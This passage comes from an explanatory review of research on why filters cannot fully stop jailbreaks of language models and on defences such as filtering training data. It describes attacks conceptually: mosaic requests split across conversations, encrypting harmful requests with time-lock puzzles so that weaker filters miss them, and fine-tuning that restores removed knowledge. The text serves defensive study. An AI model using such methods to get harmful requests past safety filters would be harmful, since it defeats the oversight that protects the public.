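and a user who knows *S* can ask for each part in a separate conversation. The filter judges every part correctly and the user still ends up with *w*. In the extreme case, a service that could give only two different answers might leak a forbidden text one binary digit at a time.

The mosaic argument, that a user can assemble forbidden output from permitted parts, is stronger or weaker depending on how much the user already knows. A model that supplies only the alphabet doesn't help anyone produce a forbidden text, because putting the letters in order requires knowing the text. The argument is most worrying where people commonly know how the parts fit together but the parts are hard to make. A user who knows enough to assemble them may also have less need of the model.

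Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument about codes does not cover filters that read the request together with the answer, and that they did not consider filters that use the model's internal activity. Anthropic's newer classifiers use both methods, but they may still miss a mosaic attack spread over several conversations.

### Filters weaker than the model

The argument about codes requires the user and the model to share a secret. Ball, Gluch and colleagues found a way to remove this requirement when the filter has much less computing power than the model. They published the result in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) and revised the paper as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

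Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its maker can produce quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of work. The best-known version, from 1996, asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*:

*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two large secret primes. Without the primes, the solver is believed to have no faster method than squaring *r* repeatedly, *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the primes and can use them to compute the result faster.

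In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits to anyone without time to solve the puzzle. Language models use random digits to choose among likely words when generating ordinary text, so the attacker can substitute these digits and produce an innocent-looking prompt. The model under attack has time to recover the digits, solve the puzzle and decrypt the request, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

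Ball and colleagues' theorem is that some model exists for which every such filter fails. They built the model in the proof for this purpose and admit that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". But they argue that an outside auditor who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for any model. They also note that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. In small experiments, disguises that took work to undo got more known jailbreaks past two open-weight filters.

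A second theorem covers filters that check a model's answers. Such a filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model, if detecting the harm takes more still. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem matters less for a plain recipe for a known poison, which an expert can recognise on sight.

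They conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. That goes further than the proof, which doesn't establish how powerful a filter any existing model needs. The proof also covers only filters that can't access the model's internals. If a model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, a probe of its internal activity might detect the request at that point.

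Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine the two lines of argument. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but none of them impossible, and that a filter can query the model only a limited number of times. Under these assumptions, some harm always remains. In their experiments, the harmful share of one Nemotron model's answers fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64.

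This is weak evidence for a permanent floor. The rate was still falling, and the researchers identified harm by looking for keywords. The theorem also seems to require the filter to pass on one of the model's answers, but a real filter can send a fixed refusal instead. Dutt and colleagues say they have not shown that alignment is impossible.

### What the proofs leave open

These results show that attacks exist, but none measures how hard it is to find one against a commercial service. Attacks on ordinary encryption exist too, since anyone who guesses the right key can read the message, but finding the key is impractical. Nobody has shown that jailbreaks must stay easy to find, or that a developer can make finding them impractical.

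The proofs also have little bearing on some designs. Glukhov and colleagues describe a service that accepts only approved requests and returns only approved answers. Its developer could in principle check every combination of request and answer, but the service would be little more than a large lookup table. Access controls avoid the problem by giving the riskiest abilities only to people the developer has reason to trust.

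### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data changes what a successful jailbreak can obtain. A model that has never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous may answer a request for an explanation, but incorrectly.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used filtered data to train the 6.9-billion-parameter models that withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training documents, while a milder one used a classifier to review some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of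 text on biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

Removing single words and phrases from training data may work better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for much larger models, although the ones they tested were tiny by current standards. They also found that a model doesn't need to know a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the filtered model declined medical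 questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects.

Models trained on filtered text can still learn the missing material through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters on filtered text and regularly interrupted the training to make them worse at predicting medical documents. For the largest model, fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical text undid the effect of filtering alone. Undoing the effect of both methods together took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly twenty times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on.

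Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens is far lower than the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, probably because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about biological threats. Predicting the style and vocabulary of a field is probably much easier than learning its facts.

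Filtering training data should protect a model better when attackers can only send it messages through a commercial service than when they can download and retrain it. But attackers can still put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, as might happen when an agent searches the web. Circuit breakers reduced this problem, but no defence tested in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An attacker who already has the right passage gains less from the model, though a capable model could still explain the passage or help apply it.

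O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no special knowledge. None of these experiments tested whether a frontier model could work out the missing facts from the general science that has to stay in its training data.

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier developers do some basic filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those developers' statements in 2025, the published details were too sparse for outsiders to judge how much the filtering contributed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users.

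### Three standards of success

The theorists mostly judge a defence by whether any jailbreak exists. Wolf and colleagues call a model unsafe against adversarial prompts if training has only made bad behaviour rarer. The US government came close to applying this standard when it restricted Fable 5 over a single disputed bypass. To meet the standard, a developer would need a guarantee covering every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of. Testing can't provide that guarantee, and the proofs suggest that mathematics won't provide it for a useful general-purpose model either. The developer could come close only by removing abilities or severely restricting the service.

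Anthropic and FAR.AI have focused more on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a whole area of misuse. A developer with this goal can tolerate scattered failures, but it needs strong classifiers for a few dangerous subjects, outsiders who keep attacking them, and a way to fix weaknesses quickly. The goal is more realistic than immunity to every jailbreak, though a single answer can sometimes do great harm. The proofs also partly apply to it, because the method in Ball and colleagues' theorem can hide any request and would therefore be a universal jailbreak against the model they construct.

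Glukhov and colleagues argue for treating misuse as a security problem, in which the aim is to manage risks that nobody can eliminate. The standard is then to make attacks take more money or effort than they are worth. FAR.AI's dollar estimates and the UK AI Security Institute's records of expert time are attempts to measure progress towards it. O'Brien and colleagues apply similar reasoning to open-weight models. They write that fine-tuning for a few thousand more steps is cheap, but that good data on a dangerous subject may be expensive. One relatively harmless research dataset, with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

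Cost is the most practical of the three standards and the hardest to set, because attackers differ in what they can afford. An amount that deters a petty fraudster may be trivial to a government. Attackers can also share a jailbreak, so one that costs $100,000 to find effectively costs $100 each if a thousand people use it. A developer who relies on cost therefore has to make jailbreaks expensive to find, and also detect and fix them before they spread. The cost can also fall without any change to the model, as AI agents get better at finding attacks.
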